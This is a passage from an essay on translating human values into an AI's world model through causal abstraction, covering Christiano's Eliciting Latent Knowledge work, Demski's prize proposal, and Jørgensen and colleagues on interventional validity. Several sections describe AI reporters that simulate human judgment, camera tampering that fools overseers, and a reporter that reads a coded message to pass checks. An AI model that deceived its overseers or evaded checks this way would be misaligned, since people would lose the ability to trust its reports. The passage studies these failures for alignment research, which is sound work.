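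One experiment applied a simplified version of the method to agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered tables were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly as 1/√n.

A variant of the theorem assumes that the agent is competent only by the standards of its own world model. The method then recovers that model, whether or not it is true. This version seems more useful for transferring values, since the translation has to connect the person's beliefs with the AI's. In principle, one could offer a person the same either-or choices.

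But a transition table contains less information than a causal model. If X and Y change in the same step, almost every table fits both "X causes Y" and "Y causes X". Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to a new environment than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. This is a problem for matching by actions, because an AI with new powers may well turn a familiar environment into a new one.

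Tables learned from past records can also mislead. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) explains that such a table gives the effects of actions only under certain conditions, chiefly that the actions were chosen at random, or at least that nothing outside the recorded state influenced both the choice and the result. Otherwise it only predicts what tends to follow each action. If the owners of the diamond have only ever moved it after hearing rumours of a burglary, a table learned from their records might show burglaries following the move. Two models could agree on that table and both be wrong about what moving the diamond does.

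### Actions that no human has

The main objection is that an AI will do things no human could do, and agreement on human actions seems to guarantee nothing about those actions. A person's tables have no entry for splicing a recording into a wire inside a wall, or for anything done in a millisecond.

If the two models agree about every single action from every starting state, they also agree about every sequence of those actions, however long. The list therefore still covers an AI that plans better than people but takes only the same actions, which answers part of the objection. The answer is weaker if the match is only approximate, as in the corridor. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, a plan of 100 steps has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once.

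An AI that can take actions people can't is a harder case. One might reply that its actions matter only through the states they lead to, and that the test already covers every state, including those people can't bring about. The AI then doesn't need a human action that corresponds to splicing a wire, as long as it values the resulting state correctly.

Another invented example suggests where this reply fails. A woman wants to stand at the right end of a real corridor with four places. Her model records which place she is in and whether the corridor is real or simulated. Her actions are moving left and moving right, which work the same way in both corridors. The AI's model has the same eight states, but the AI can also put a headset on her that shows a perfect copy of the corridor. Among translations that assign each state one definite counterpart, the test fixes her place completely, by the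 argument about end walls. It still allows four ways to translate whether the corridor is real or simulated: keep the two correct, swap them, treat every state as real, or treat every state as simulated.

If the woman starts out without the headset, Kosoy's condition on the starting state requires that state to translate to "real", which rules out two of the four. In one of the remaining two the headset counts as a simulation, and in the other it counts as reality. An AI that used the second would count fitting the headset and walking her to the simulated right end as a complete success.

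In Kosoy's framework these would be two hypotheses that fit all the woman's observations equally well, and Kosoy names ambiguity between such hypotheses as an open question. The woman's prior may well favour the sensible one, which is another reason to hand over the prior along with the values. But then the prior, rather than the list of actions, resolves the ambiguity. The list would be enough if the woman could put the headset on herself, because in her own model that action leads to "simulated".

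The list could also include actions that nobody can carry out, which Cohen calls virtual actions. He borrows an example from Pearl, in which people can sensibly ask what would happen to the tides if the moon were removed, though no policy of theirs would remove it. He writes that it is "currently not clear" which virtual actions to admit, and suggests that perhaps only physically possible ones matter. That would put wires and headsets on the list no matter who can reach them. Someone would also have to know what is physically possible, and a capable AI will probably know more about this than the people whose values it is supposed to serve. Each new action also needs a prediction from the human model to compare with the AI model's, and the woman's model makes no prediction about headsets unless she can at least picture one.

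## What people can describe or imagine

The woman in the corridor has no headset, but she can imagine wearing one and say that the corridor would look the same but be a simulation. So her model predicts the result of an action she can't take. A list of interventions could include everything people can describe in this way, even if no one can carry it out. Paul Christiano proposed something close to this in his 2021 essay on world-model mismatches. He found the idea appealing but couldn't get it to work.

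### Changes put into words

In the essay, a state of a model is a whole history, such as a set of objects and their movements over time. S contains the histories in the human model and S′ the histories in the AI model. The intended translation, c: S′ → S, plays the role of τ. Christiano worries that an AI will instead learn a map c* that predicts the camera's video from an AI-level history, then assigns probabilities to the human-level histories that could explain the video. This map may be easier to learn, because the two models already contain everything it needs, while c may itself be complicated.

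In his cat example, c maps the AI-level history with a real cat, real′, to "real" and the one with a hacked video, fake′, to "fake", while c* maps both to "real".

Christiano noticed that the two maps also treat neighbouring histories differently. In some histories close to fake′, the hack is a little clumsier and people can see that something is wrong. The wanted translation sends both fake′ and these clumsier versions to "fake" or histories close to it. But c* sends fake′ to "real" and the clumsier versions to histories near "fake", so a slight change in the hack changes the result a lot.

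To make use of this, he imagines a set T of changes described in ordinary language, such as "suppose the camera rotated a little to the left". For each change t, f(t, s) is the human-level history that results from making the change to s, and f′(t, s′) is the AI-level history that results from making it to s′. The translation then has to satisfy

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)) for every t and s′.

This is the agreement test with sentences instead of interventions. The same sentence applies at both levels, so there seems to be no choice left to make about the intervention map ω.

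Suppose the hack plays a fixed recording, and let t be the rotation of the camera. In the AI's model, the cat stays in the middle of the screen when the camera turns, because the recording keeps playing. The wanted translation passes, since applying t before or after translating gives a hacked camera that has turned. With c*, applying t before translating gives a real cat and a camera that never moved, because that best explains the unchanged picture. Applying t after translating gives a real cat and a camera that has turned, so the cat is now at one side of the picture. The two histories differ, so c* fails.

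A more sophisticated hack could shift the recording whenever the camera turned, and c* would then pass the rotation test. It would still fail on "suppose someone took the cat out of the room". There is no cat to remove in fake′, so the video would still show one, whereas the human model predicts an empty room. T would need to include many different changes, but people can describe them in ordinary language.

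### What a sentence does to the AI's history

People can describe what f does because it concerns their own model. But f′ has to specify what "rotate the camera" does to a history that may not contain anything called a camera. Nobody can write this down, so the AI would have to learn it. Christiano reports that such relationships among AI-level histories are very hard to learn, except by using c* to carry over the relationships in the human model.

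The test excludes very little if the AI learns f′ together with the translation and nothing else constrains f′. If a translation k reaches every human-level history, then for each t and s′ it sends at least one AI-level history to f(t, k(s′)). Choosing such a history as f′(t, s′) makes the equation hold by construction. Under c*, for example, "take the cat out of the room" can mean "make the camera show an empty room". In fake′, someone would do this by editing the recording. The derived map ω_τ caused similar trouble in the vault, where tampering with the wire counted as putting the diamond back.

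c* doesn't reach every human-level history, because it never returns "fake" when the fakery is undetectable. The sentence "suppose someone replaced the cat with a video and nobody could tell" therefore rules out c* whatever f′ is, since no AI-level history translates to the required result. But it doesn't rule out a slightly different bad translation, which reads the video as c* does unless some unimportant detail of the AI-level history has an unusual value, in which case it returns "fake". The sentence can then mean "change that detail".

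*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which records a week's work with Christiano on the same problem, moves it to a simpler world. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. In the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report of December 2021, Christiano and colleagues worked out a version of the problem in this world. The AI models individual cells, while people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. From patterns in these counts, people infer objects, such as a type D that consists of five cells and moves diagonally.

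For the change "suppose this D were gone", the right f′ deletes the five cells that make up the D. But whoever writes f′ must already know which pattern of cells is a D, and the translation was supposed to supply that knowledge. A wrong f′ could delete five other live cells in the same block, and people would at first see the same drop in the count.

### Attempts to get round the obstacle

The Eliciting Latent Knowledge report contains a related idea that doesn't need f′. It compares a reporter's answers about many situations instead of changing one situation, where the reporter is the component that answers people's questions. Suppose that two situations look almost the same, but tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. The reporter may be simulating human judgment if it mentions tampering only where people could see it.

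Christiano and colleagues describe a subtler case. A robber will steal the diamond unless the AI stops him. Afterwards, the diamond can appear safe either because the AI stopped him, which happens in 1% of cases, or because something tampered with the camera, which happens in another 1%. Some action plans repeatedly read one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt the camera. The AI knows that these plans raise the chance of tampering to 49%. People can see the repeated reading but don't think it matters, so they still put the chance at 1%.

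Under these plans, the AI expects the diamond to look safe half the time. The direct translator, which reports what the AI believes, gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the diamond is safe, and treats the two as independent. The human simulator works from the video. A person who saw the diamond there would think tampering and safety about equally likely, so the simulator gives each a 25% chance and almost never reports both. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. A checker could therefore penalise reporters that treat tampering and safety as alternatives.

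A bad reporter could learn to pass the check by working out which patterns the checkers look for and adjusting its answers to offset them. This might take little computation, because the reporter could find where people's beliefs are wrong using a model only twice the size of the human one, even if the AI's own model were a trillion times larger.

The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for better ideas, which drew 197 proposals. Abram Demski's proposal comes closest to Christiano's equation, and it replaces the missing f′ with a procedure. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the procedure runs as follows:

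1. People question the reporter about a situation and choose a "what if", such as "what if the diamond were not in the vault?"
2. A search finds the smallest change to the AI's internal state that makes the reporter give the requested answer.
3. The AI recomputes everything downstream of the change.
4. The reporter answers other questions about the new state, and people judge whether the answers are plausible.

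In the last step, people's judgment substitutes for f. A reporter that only reads the video can't satisfy the request "the diamond is gone and the video is unchanged", because it always gives the same answer for the same video.

The contest's judges gave Demski a prize and offered two counterexamples to the proposal. First, the AI may spread each fact over so much of its internal state that nobody can change one fact cleanly. Second, the reporter could check a fixed part of the AI's state. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If it looks altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message describing the "what if" and answers as a person who knew about it would. Writing a short message takes a much smaller change than moving the diamond in the AI's picture of the world, so the search in the second step selects the message. The "unimportant detail" in the cat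 example works the same way.

Demski noticed this problem himself. His *ELK Thought Dump* suggests looking for reporters that always consult the same place, but a message doesn't have to stay in one place. Another suggestion is to have one reporter make the change and a separately trained one answer the questions, so that the second doesn't know the first one's code. An implausible answer then shows that at least one of the reporters is bad, but not which one.

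Demski also explains that f′ can't simply be a change to the AI's internal numbers, because changing the AI's beliefs can differ from changing the world it believes in. In a computer model of a hurricane that runs forward in time, raising the air pressure at one point has roughly the effects it would have in the real storm. But an AI also reasons backwards from evidence. If it infers rain from wet streets, changing its belief that the streets are wet changes its belief about the rain, although wetting a street doesn't make it rain.

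He also suggests a way to handle mistakes in the human model, which can make the right translation fail. People are usually unsure how things cause each other, so he would compare the reporter's answers with several causal models and average the mismatches, weighting each model by the probability people give it. A translation that fits only improbable models would then score badly, and one mistaken prediction would no longer be enough to reject the right translation.

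The mathematician Sam Marks submitted a version of Christiano's point about neighbouring histories. A robber puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on, until the movement fits between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the last two attempts. The human simulator reports that the diamond is gone for every attempt except the last, for which it reports that the diamond is safe. Penalising such jumps requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the AI's internal state may be a poor guide to that. If the AI stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but corresponds to a large change in the world.

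Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking why a translation passes. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. The direct translator's answers would fit this expectation because something in the AI's model connects the two facts, while the human simulator's would fit because it searches for a consistent story. Knowing the reason would therefore separate a translation that matches the AI's model from one that makes up its own f′, but they concede that they can't say precisely what a "reason" is.

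### More ways to make the video lie

The vault example shows what imagined changes could achieve if the problem of f′ were solved. The object translation takes the diamond variable D from the atoms A, the signal translation takes it from the wire F, and the picture translation takes it from the screen P. People's reading of each action again stays fixed, so carrying the diamond counts as setting D, while painting on the screen and tampering with the wire both count as setting the video, V.

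All three translations passed when the list contained only interventions in which someone carries the diamond. The picture translation fails when the list also includes "someone paints on the screen", P ← v. If the diamond is in the vault and someone paints the screen blank, the AI-level state is A = 1, F = 1, P = 0. In the human model, V ← 0 leaves the diamond where it is, so D should be 1. The object and signal translations give 1, but the picture translation gives 0.

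The next intervention to add is "someone tampers with the wire", F ← v. If the diamond is gone and someone plays a recording on the wire, then A = 0, F = 1 and P = 1. In the human model, the video shows a diamond but the diamond is gone. The signal translation gives D = 1 and fails, while the object translation gives D = 0 and passes.

The same reasoning applies to all 64 translations that passed the original test.

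| Ways of acting on the list | AI-level states where the test fixes D | Translations that pass | Object | Signal | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the diamond | 2 of 8 | 64 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Also painting on the screen | 4 of 8 | 16 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Also tampering with the wire | 6 of 8 | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Also doing both of these at once | 8 of 8 | 1 | Yes | No | No |

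Painting the screen adds V ← 0 and V ← 1 to the human-level list. Tampering with the wire adds nothing to it, because people count both actions as making the video show something. It helps only as a new way to implement an intervention already on the list. Even every joint setting of D and V wouldn't have rejected the signal translation if people had implemented them all by carrying the diamond and painting the screen. So a designer who wants to exclude bad translations should ask people for many different ways a video could mislead them.

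People don't have to think of every way to tamper with a chain like this one, because tampering at one link rules out any translation that reads D from that link or a later one. If the computer's memory sat between the wire and the screen, tampering with the wire would also rule out a translation that read D from the memory, even if nobody had thought of corrupting the memory. It wouldn't rule out a translation that read D from the light entering the lens. To rule that one out, someone has to think of holding a photograph in front of the camera.

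However, not all bad translations read a single link. In the third row of the table, four translations pass because no listed action produces the states (0, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1), so a translation can assign D any value there. In general, a translation passes if it is wrong only in states that no listed action produces. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar reporter, which detects every kind of tampering that people understand but misses an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that people don't know.

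### Conceivable interventions

If the list contains what people can imagine, someone has to decide what counts as imaginable. Philosophers have debated a similar question about causes. James Woodward holds that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. By "possible" he means conceptually possible, so the intervention must make sense even if nobody can carry it out.

Woodward's example is that the moon causes the tides. No one can move the moon, and perhaps nothing in nature could move it without side effects, since any body heavy enough to do so would also pull on the sea. Woodward thinks the causal claim still makes sense, because we can use Newtonian physics to calculate what the tides would do if only the moon's position changed.

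The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger objected in 2012 that if an intervention need only be logically possible, and the laws of physics settle what would happen, a theory of causation could leave interventions out. This is a serious objection to a theory that explains causation by interventions. It matters less for a translation of values, which needs interventions only as test cases for comparing two models. The human model's equations determine what would follow from an imagined change, just as Newton's theory does for the moon.

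A more troubling objection is that people can imagine too much. "Suppose the ghosts were happy" makes perfect sense to Anna, so a list of the interventions she can imagine would include ones on her ghosts. Using that list would rule out an accurate AI model, just as using a list of all settings would.

A list of what a person can coherently imagine is less vulnerable to impossible pixel counts. She might at first think she can imagine a picture with 5,000 black pixels in its upper half and none in its left half, until she notices that the two halves share a quarter of the picture. The list then leaves out this combination, and she can discover the problem by thinking, without knowing anything about the AI's model. But many combinations that are impossible in nature seem coherent however long one thinks about them, unless one knows the relevant science.

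Woodward also requires a clear idea of what changing the variable would involve. He doubts that people have one for turning another creature into a raven, so he is wary of the claim that being a raven causes a bird to be black. Dong has similar worries about race. This requirement would keep some vague sentences off the list, such as "suppose her childhood had been good", until someone specified which childhood they meant.

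### What comes to mind

A designer collecting imaginable changes would probably start by asking people what could happen. Psychologists have studied how people answer such questions, and the answers leave out many of the events that would be most useful in the vault.

Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman (2017) asked people whether various events were possible. They report on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2017) that people who had to answer quickly more often judged immoral events to be impossible. The effect was weaker for irrational events. They found something similar when they asked what a person "could", "might" or "may" do. The effect shrinks when people have time to reflect, according to the statement of significance reproduced in MindBlog's *A moralistic bias in our default representation of what is possible* (2017).

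In *The moral landscape of war*, Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the basic effect in a registered report, a study whose plan reviewers approve before data collection, and tested whether a war setting changes the effect. The effect is even stronger in children. Three- to five-year-olds judge that stealing is impossible and would require magic about as often as they judge this of events that break the laws of physics.

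Phillips regards the effect as a useful shortcut. He explains in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* that ignoring immoral and irrational actions saves effort because they are seldom good solutions to a problem. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, review research across the cognitive sciences and conclude that the actions people consider by default are likely and generally valuable.

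Tampering with a security camera is usually neither likely nor valuable, and it is a crime. People listing the first interventions they think of would therefore tend to omit the ones that ruled out the signal and picture translations. This bias may be weaker when people think about strangers. In Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips suggests that people use the moral shortcut to govern their own actions and to predict those of people close to them, but think less restrictively about dangers from others. If he is right, the owners might think of a burglar cutting the wire sooner than of their own guard doing it.

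Other experiments ask people to read about a bad outcome and say how things could have gone differently. People tend to change events that somebody controlled. In two experiments, McCloy and Byrne (2000, *Counterfactual thinking about controllable events*) also found that readers change controllable actions more often when the actions are inappropriate. In the second experiment, this held whether the outcome was good or bad, and whether it was normal or exceptional for the person concerned.

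Earlier work suggested that when people imagine how an outcome could have been avoided, they focus more on enablers, the events that allowed it to happen, than on its causes. Frosch, Hancock and Egan (2015) tested whether control also matters. Their two experiments used stories in which a cause and an enabler together led to a bad outcome, and varied which of the two somebody could control. When only one was controllable, participants more often imagined undoing that one. After a theft, for example, the owners might well say "if only we had locked the door" because the lock was under their control.

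The tendency also depends on who is imagining. *Post-decisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers* (Girotto, 2007) reports eight studies comparing people who read about a failure with people who experienced it. The readers' story was about a character who chose to tackle a problem and failed to solve it, and the other group made the same choice and failed themselves. Readers imagined that the character had made another choice, while the people who had failed imagined that the problem had been different. So a designer who questions bystanders may get a different list of interventions from one who questions the people involved.

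These experiments measure what people think of unprompted or in a hurry. Most people can imagine a cut wire once somebody mentions it, so the results are useful evidence about how to collect a list of interventions but only weak evidence about the limits of imagination. A designer could avoid much of the bias by asking directly about crimes, accidents and uncontrollable events.

### First thoughts or considered ones

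The vault example supports using what people think of after reflection, because they overlook tampering at first. Reflection also removes incoherent items from the list, such as the impossible pixel counts. Both the additions and the removals seem to be improvements.

Phillips and Cushman's third finding, however, was that people's judgments about whether somebody was forced to do something followed their quick sense of what was possible rather than their reflective one. These judgments depend on what else the person could have done. Most people would say that a cashier who hands over money at gunpoint was forced to, though on reflection they would agree that he could have refused. An AI that used only the reflective sense of "could" might conclude that he had a free choice, and so misjudge something people care about.

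This is a reason to put people's quick sense of what is possible into the human model, in the equation for "forced". The list of interventions should still include "suppose the cashier had refused", because people can grasp that supposition and say what would follow, and a translation of "forced" ought to give the right answer for it. People's first thoughts about what is possible can be right for modeling how they judge a cashier but wrong for deciding which interventions a designer should test.

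If the list contains the interventions people think of, a designer must also decide how long people should think. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera system with a hundred software weaknesses that a person could find by looking. An attacker thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9, while a defender who thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A list compiled from either person's thoughts would miss most of the hundred, so a designer would have to combine many people's ideas or give them much more time.

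The AI could help people think of more interventions, but they would then depend on AI systems for the list that is supposed to check an AI. Even if those systems are honest, the list may have no natural end. The Alignment Research Center discusses training a reporter on the judgments of a series of overseers, each more careful than the last, in the hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate an overseer somewhat more careful than any in the series, who would still miss some kinds of tampering.

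Longer reflection can also change the human model itself. People who study how cameras and computers work add variables to their model of the world and can then imagine changes to those too. Christiano and colleagues go further and suppose that people adopt whichever model predicts best. In the worst case, they say, that model doesn't include familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. People could then imagine far more changes than before, but they might no longer be able to imagine that the diamond is gone.

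## Which action counts as which intervention

To test a translation against "suppose the diamond were gone", someone has to decide which actions count as that intervention. A thief could carry the diamond out, a chemist could burn it, or a museum could swap it for glass. In the vault example, people decided this before the test began, using their own interpretation of each action. The result depended on that interpretation, which didn't come from the human model.

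Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Luigi Gresele and Sebastian Weichwald examine where such a reading of actions as interventions could come from. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, they find that the most natural reading makes every model true by definition, and that each way of avoiding this has a drawback.

### A prediction that cannot fail

In an opening dialogue, Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both average 0, A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. He wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B and suggests a test: if he sets B to 5, A will go on varying as before. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but now A is always 1. Sofia objects that he intervened on A as well. He tries something else, and this time B is 5 and A varies as before. Sofia takes this as proof that she was right.

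If B caused A, setting B to 5 would have moved A's average to 2.5. But Sofia would have rejected any action with that result, telling Omar that he had changed A too and should try again. She accepts only actions that don't affect A, so her prediction comes true whether A causes B or B causes A.

Jørgensen and colleagues trace the mistake to using the word "intervention" for both actions and changes to a model. An action is something people can do in the world, and it produces a probability distribution over detailed measurements, such as the pixels of an image. An intervention is a change to a mathematical model whose variables summarise those measurements, as τ does. Their models are causal Bayesian networks, which give each variable a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes, instead of an equation as in the causal models above. An intervention replaces some of these distributions.

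An interpretation takes an action and a list of interventions and returns those that the action counts as, which may be none, one or several. The model is interventionally valid if every action that counts as a listed intervention has the result that the model predicts for that intervention. This is the consistency half of the agreement test, with actions in the world in place of interventions in the AI model. Coverage is optional here, so an intervention doesn't make the model invalid just because no action counts as it.

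The obvious interpretation uses the model's own definition of an intervention. An action counts as setting B if it gives B the right values, doesn't change how any other variable depends on its causes, and creates no dependencies that the model's graph excludes. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that these conditions hold exactly when the action produces the distribution the model predicts. Every model that fits the data collected when nobody acts is therefore valid for every list of interventions, and no experiment can refute it. For Omar's data, "A causes B" and "B causes A" are both valid.

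In the vault example, all 64 translations that passed when the owners could only carry the diamond would still pass under this interpretation, no matter how many actions we added. If tampering with the wire gave an unexpected combination of D and V, it would count as an intervention on both. Christiano ran into much the same problem when an AI could learn what "rotate the camera" means together with the translation.

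### Four demands that lead back to the circle

One might hope to find a better interpretation by writing down what a good one should do. Jørgensen and colleagues list four demands, besides the basic one that an action must give the variables it sets the right values:

- If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for a listed intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action can't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
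- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on what else is on the list.
- An action that creates dependencies the model's graph excludes counts as no intervention at all.

They prove that only the circular interpretation meets all four demands, at least for actions that change the distribution of the model's variables. Suppose an action counts as some intervention d. By the fourth demand, its result fits the model's graph, so some intervention b in the model reproduces that result, if necessary by resetting every variable. Add b to the list. By the first demand the action counts as b, and by the third it still counts as d. By the second, the model must predict the same result for d as for b, which is the result the action produced. So the model's prediction for d must be right.

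Avoiding the circle requires giving up at least one demand. Giving up only the fourth doesn't help when the model has an arrow between every pair of variables, as any two-variable model with an arrow does. Jørgensen and colleagues can avoid the circle by giving up only the third, but their construction ranks interventions in an arbitrary order and they don't expect it to be useful. The remaining options are to give up the first or the second demand.

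### Total cholesterol

In Jørgensen and colleagues' version of the cholesterol example, LDL and HDL vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, in stylised units that can be negative. Total cholesterol is their sum, and heart disease is a score with mean 2·LDL − HDL and variance 1. A researcher who records only the total and the score finds that the score averages half the total. When the total is one unit above average, LDL and HDL usually contribute half a unit each, and 2·½ − ½ = ½. The natural coarse model, in which the total causes heart disease with a slope of ½, fits the records perfectly.

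Suppose a diet raises everyone's LDL by 1 and leaves HDL unchanged. The total rises by 1, so the model predicts an average score of ½, but the actual average is 2. A diet that raised HDL by 1 instead would have given an average of −1.

Under the circular interpretation, this result does not count against the model. At any given total, the score is now 1.5 higher than before, so the diet counts as an intervention on both total cholesterol and heart disease, and it does not test the prediction about changing the total alone. Only diets that raise LDL and HDL equally count as raising the total alone, and the prediction is correct for them.

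One solution is to count only perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes completely. Under the LDL diet, the heart score still varies with the total, so the diet isn't a perfect intervention on heart disease. It counts only as raising the total, and the model gets the effect of that wrong. This solution gives up the first demand, because the diet no longer counts as the imperfect intervention on both variables that matches its result. The researcher can refute the model using only the total and the heart score under the diet, without knowing about LDL or HDL.

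Another option is to count every variable separately. If an action changes two variables, it counts as changing both, as changing the first alone and as changing the second alone, and the model has to be right about all three. This rule gives up the second demand and in effect treats every action as an intervention on a single variable. The LDL diet is still a counterexample to the model.

Reversing the arrow doesn't give a valid model either. If heart disease caused total cholesterol, we would infer from the records that the total averages one sixth of the heart disease score. A diet that raises LDL by ½ raises the average score to 1, so it counts as setting the score at that level. The reversed model predicts an average total of 1/6, but the actual average is ½. Because the total and the score vary together, any model of the two needs an arrow between them, so no model of the pair is valid.

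Both rules can also reject good models. Suppose a thief carries out the diamond and paints a picture of it on the screen. The single-variable rule counts this as setting D to 0, so the human model predicts a blank screen. The model fails even with the correct translation, because the thief also changed the screen. The rule about perfect interventions avoids this error by counting the theft as setting both variables, but it fails when an action fixes one variable completely and partly alters another.

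### The simplest action

The last solution that Jørgensen and colleagues recommend considering starts from a thought experiment. A man with a sedentary life wonders how smoking a pack of cigarettes over one week would affect his heart. Researchers pay similar people to do it, but the participants start a strenuous exercise routine to compensate, so the study measures the combined effect of smoking and exercise. The researchers can't ask them to keep everything else fixed, because smokers also carry lighters and take breaks, and because the study is meant to measure changes in the participants' hearts.

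The trouble seems to be that smoking and exercising isn't the simplest way to take up smoking. So this rule keeps only the simplest of the actions that count under the single-variable rule. It gives up the first two demands, and it needs a measure of how complicated each action is that comes from outside the model. Counting how many of the model's variables an action changes would make the test circular again, because the count depends on the model being tested.

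With a suitable measure of complexity, a good model can remain acceptable even when people do two things at once. A thief who carries the diamond out and also paints the screen has performed a more complicated action than just carrying it out, so his action doesn't count as the simpler one.

But the result depends on the measure, as another example from Jørgensen and colleagues shows. Someone walks at random to one of six positions, with 1, 2 and 3 on the left and 4, 5 and 6 on the right. The reward is +1 at odd positions and −1 at even ones. A coarse model has only two variables, side and reward. Two of the three left positions give +1, but only one of the right positions does, so the model predicts +1 with probability 2/3 for going left and 1/3 for going right.

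Under the single-variable rule, walking to position 1 counts as going left. It always gives +1, so the model is wrong. If less specific actions are simpler, the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three left positions at random. This gives +1 two times in three, so the model is valid. Formally, complexity here is the inverse of the entropy of the position, a measure of how spread out it is. If the simplest action is instead the one that takes the fewest steps, the simplest way to go left is to walk to position 2, which is two steps away, while the other left positions are three. Walking to position 2 always gives −1, but the model gives that result a probability of only 1/3, so the model is wrong again.

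Inverse entropy suits a person who wanders, and the number of steps suits an agent in a hurry, so neither measure is obviously wrong. Suppose a woman has learned from years of wandering that the left side is better, and she asks an AI to take her there. An efficient AI would walk her to position 2 every time.

### More actions, fewer valid models

Under the rules about perfect interventions and single variables, adding actions can only rule models out, much like lengthening a list of interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that with a large set of actions, these rules may leave no valid model of variables that seem sensible.

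The total cholesterol model, for example, is valid if every diet available to people raises LDL and HDL equally. A new diet that raises only LDL makes the model invalid, even though "raise the total" was already on the list of interventions. So a person and an AI could share the same human model, translation and list, yet the model could be valid for everything the person can do but not for everything the AI can do.

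A correctly learned causal model can still mispredict what an action will do. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, A causes B, and B averages half of A. A learner sees what happens when nobody acts, when an action raises A's mean to 1 (and so B's to ½), and when another action sets B independently of A. Under standard assumptions, this is enough to recover the causal structure. A third, unseen action raises both means to 1. Under either rule it counts as raising A, so the model predicts a mean of ½ for B, but the actual mean is 1. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that one needs assumptions about every possible action, including those nobody has observed. Such assumptions seem hard to make about an AI whose abilities are still growing.

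The rule about the simplest action differs because a new action can replace an old one. If the LDL diet is the only way to raise the total, the cholesterol model is invalid. If someone then invents a pill that raises LDL and HDL equally and is simpler to take, only the pill counts as raising the total, and the model becomes valid. People can still follow the diet, but the model no longer has to predict its effects correctly.

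### Valid coarse models and valid fine ones

Jørgensen and colleagues show that a human model can be invalid even when it is a τ-abstraction of a valid AI model. τ-abstraction is Beckers and Halpern's definition, which calculates the intervention map ω_τ from the translation τ. The example is again the four-valued variable that τ translates into two binary digits, which the coarse model treats as independent. Under the single-variable rule, fixing the fine variable at 1, which translates to (0, 0), counts as setting the second digit to 0. The coarse model then predicts that the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but it is always 0.

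A defender of τ-abstraction could reply that ω_τ counts the action as setting both digits, and that the coarse model is right about that intervention. So the example partly reflects a conflict between two interpretations. But ω_τ only maps interventions in the fine model to interventions in the coarse model, and someone still has to decide which actions count as interventions in the fine model. An even finer model could settle this, but the same question would then arise about that model. Jørgensen and colleagues call this an infinite regress. They think it stops in artificial neural networks, where the network is itself a causal model and setting a neuron's activation is unambiguous, but they regard this as an exception.

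A coarse model can also be valid when the fine model is not. Suppose X₁ and X₂ vary independently, X₃ is their sum plus noise, and people can set X₁, X₂ or both. The fine model is invalid under the single-variable rule, because setting both counts as setting X₁ alone, and the model then wrongly predicts that X₂ will keep varying. A coarse model that contains only the sum X₁ + X₂ and X₃ is valid for every list, because X₃ responds the same way however someone changes the sum.

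This valid coarse model isn't a τ-abstraction of the fine one. Under ω_τ, setting X₁ alone counts as doing nothing, like setting a single input in the averages example, even though setting X₁ changes the sum. Someone who accepted only τ-abstractions would reject a human model that correctly predicts the effects of everything anyone can do. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest judging a transformation by whether it gives a valid model, rather than by intuitions about which models ought to count as abstractions of others.

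### Confounding made by the implementation

Disagreement about how to implement an intervention can also change what the causal structure seems to be. Two variables are usually called confounded if a hidden common cause affects both, so that observational data are misleading about the effect of changing one of them. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) shows that variables can appear confounded or unconfounded depending on how someone carries out a coarse intervention.

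In their example, two identical shops each sell two products. Suppose the prices are 2 and 4, and sales of the two products vary independently and by the same amount. Both owners want to know how revenue depends on the total number of items sold. An extra item is equally likely to be either product, so in the records revenue rises by 3 per item on average.

The first owner sets the total by reproducing the mix of products that usually goes with it, and revenue rises by 3 per item, as in the records. The second owner lets the cheaper product sell as usual and advertises the other until the total reaches the target, and revenue rises by 4 per item. Her result differs from the records, as it would if a hidden cause affected both sales and revenue, but neither shop has such a cause.

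Now suppose there is a real hidden cause. The shops sell some items at a reduced price of 1, and everyone who takes one also buys the same product at full price. The records then show revenue rising by 4 per full-price item, of which 1 comes from the reduced item sold with it. An owner who raises full-price sales in the usual mix gains only 3 per item and discovers the confounding. An owner who holds sales of the cheaper product at their average and sells more of the more expensive one gains 4, which matches the records, so the confounding stays hidden. Zhu and colleagues show that an implementation can hide the confounding in this way only if the full prices differ enough.

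One response is to use only coarse variables for which the implementation makes no difference. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), setting a coarse cause to some value means putting the fine variables into any state that has that value. This works if all those states have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues think such variables are rare in practice, and they instead define a coarse intervention to include a probability distribution over the fine states that would realise it.

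They call a distribution natural if it is the one that holds when nobody intervenes. They prove that if the fine model has no confounding, natural implementations create none in the coarse model. The first owner's method is natural in this sense. They acknowledge the drawback that the natural implementation depends on the population, so the same intervention would mean something else in a town with different buying habits.

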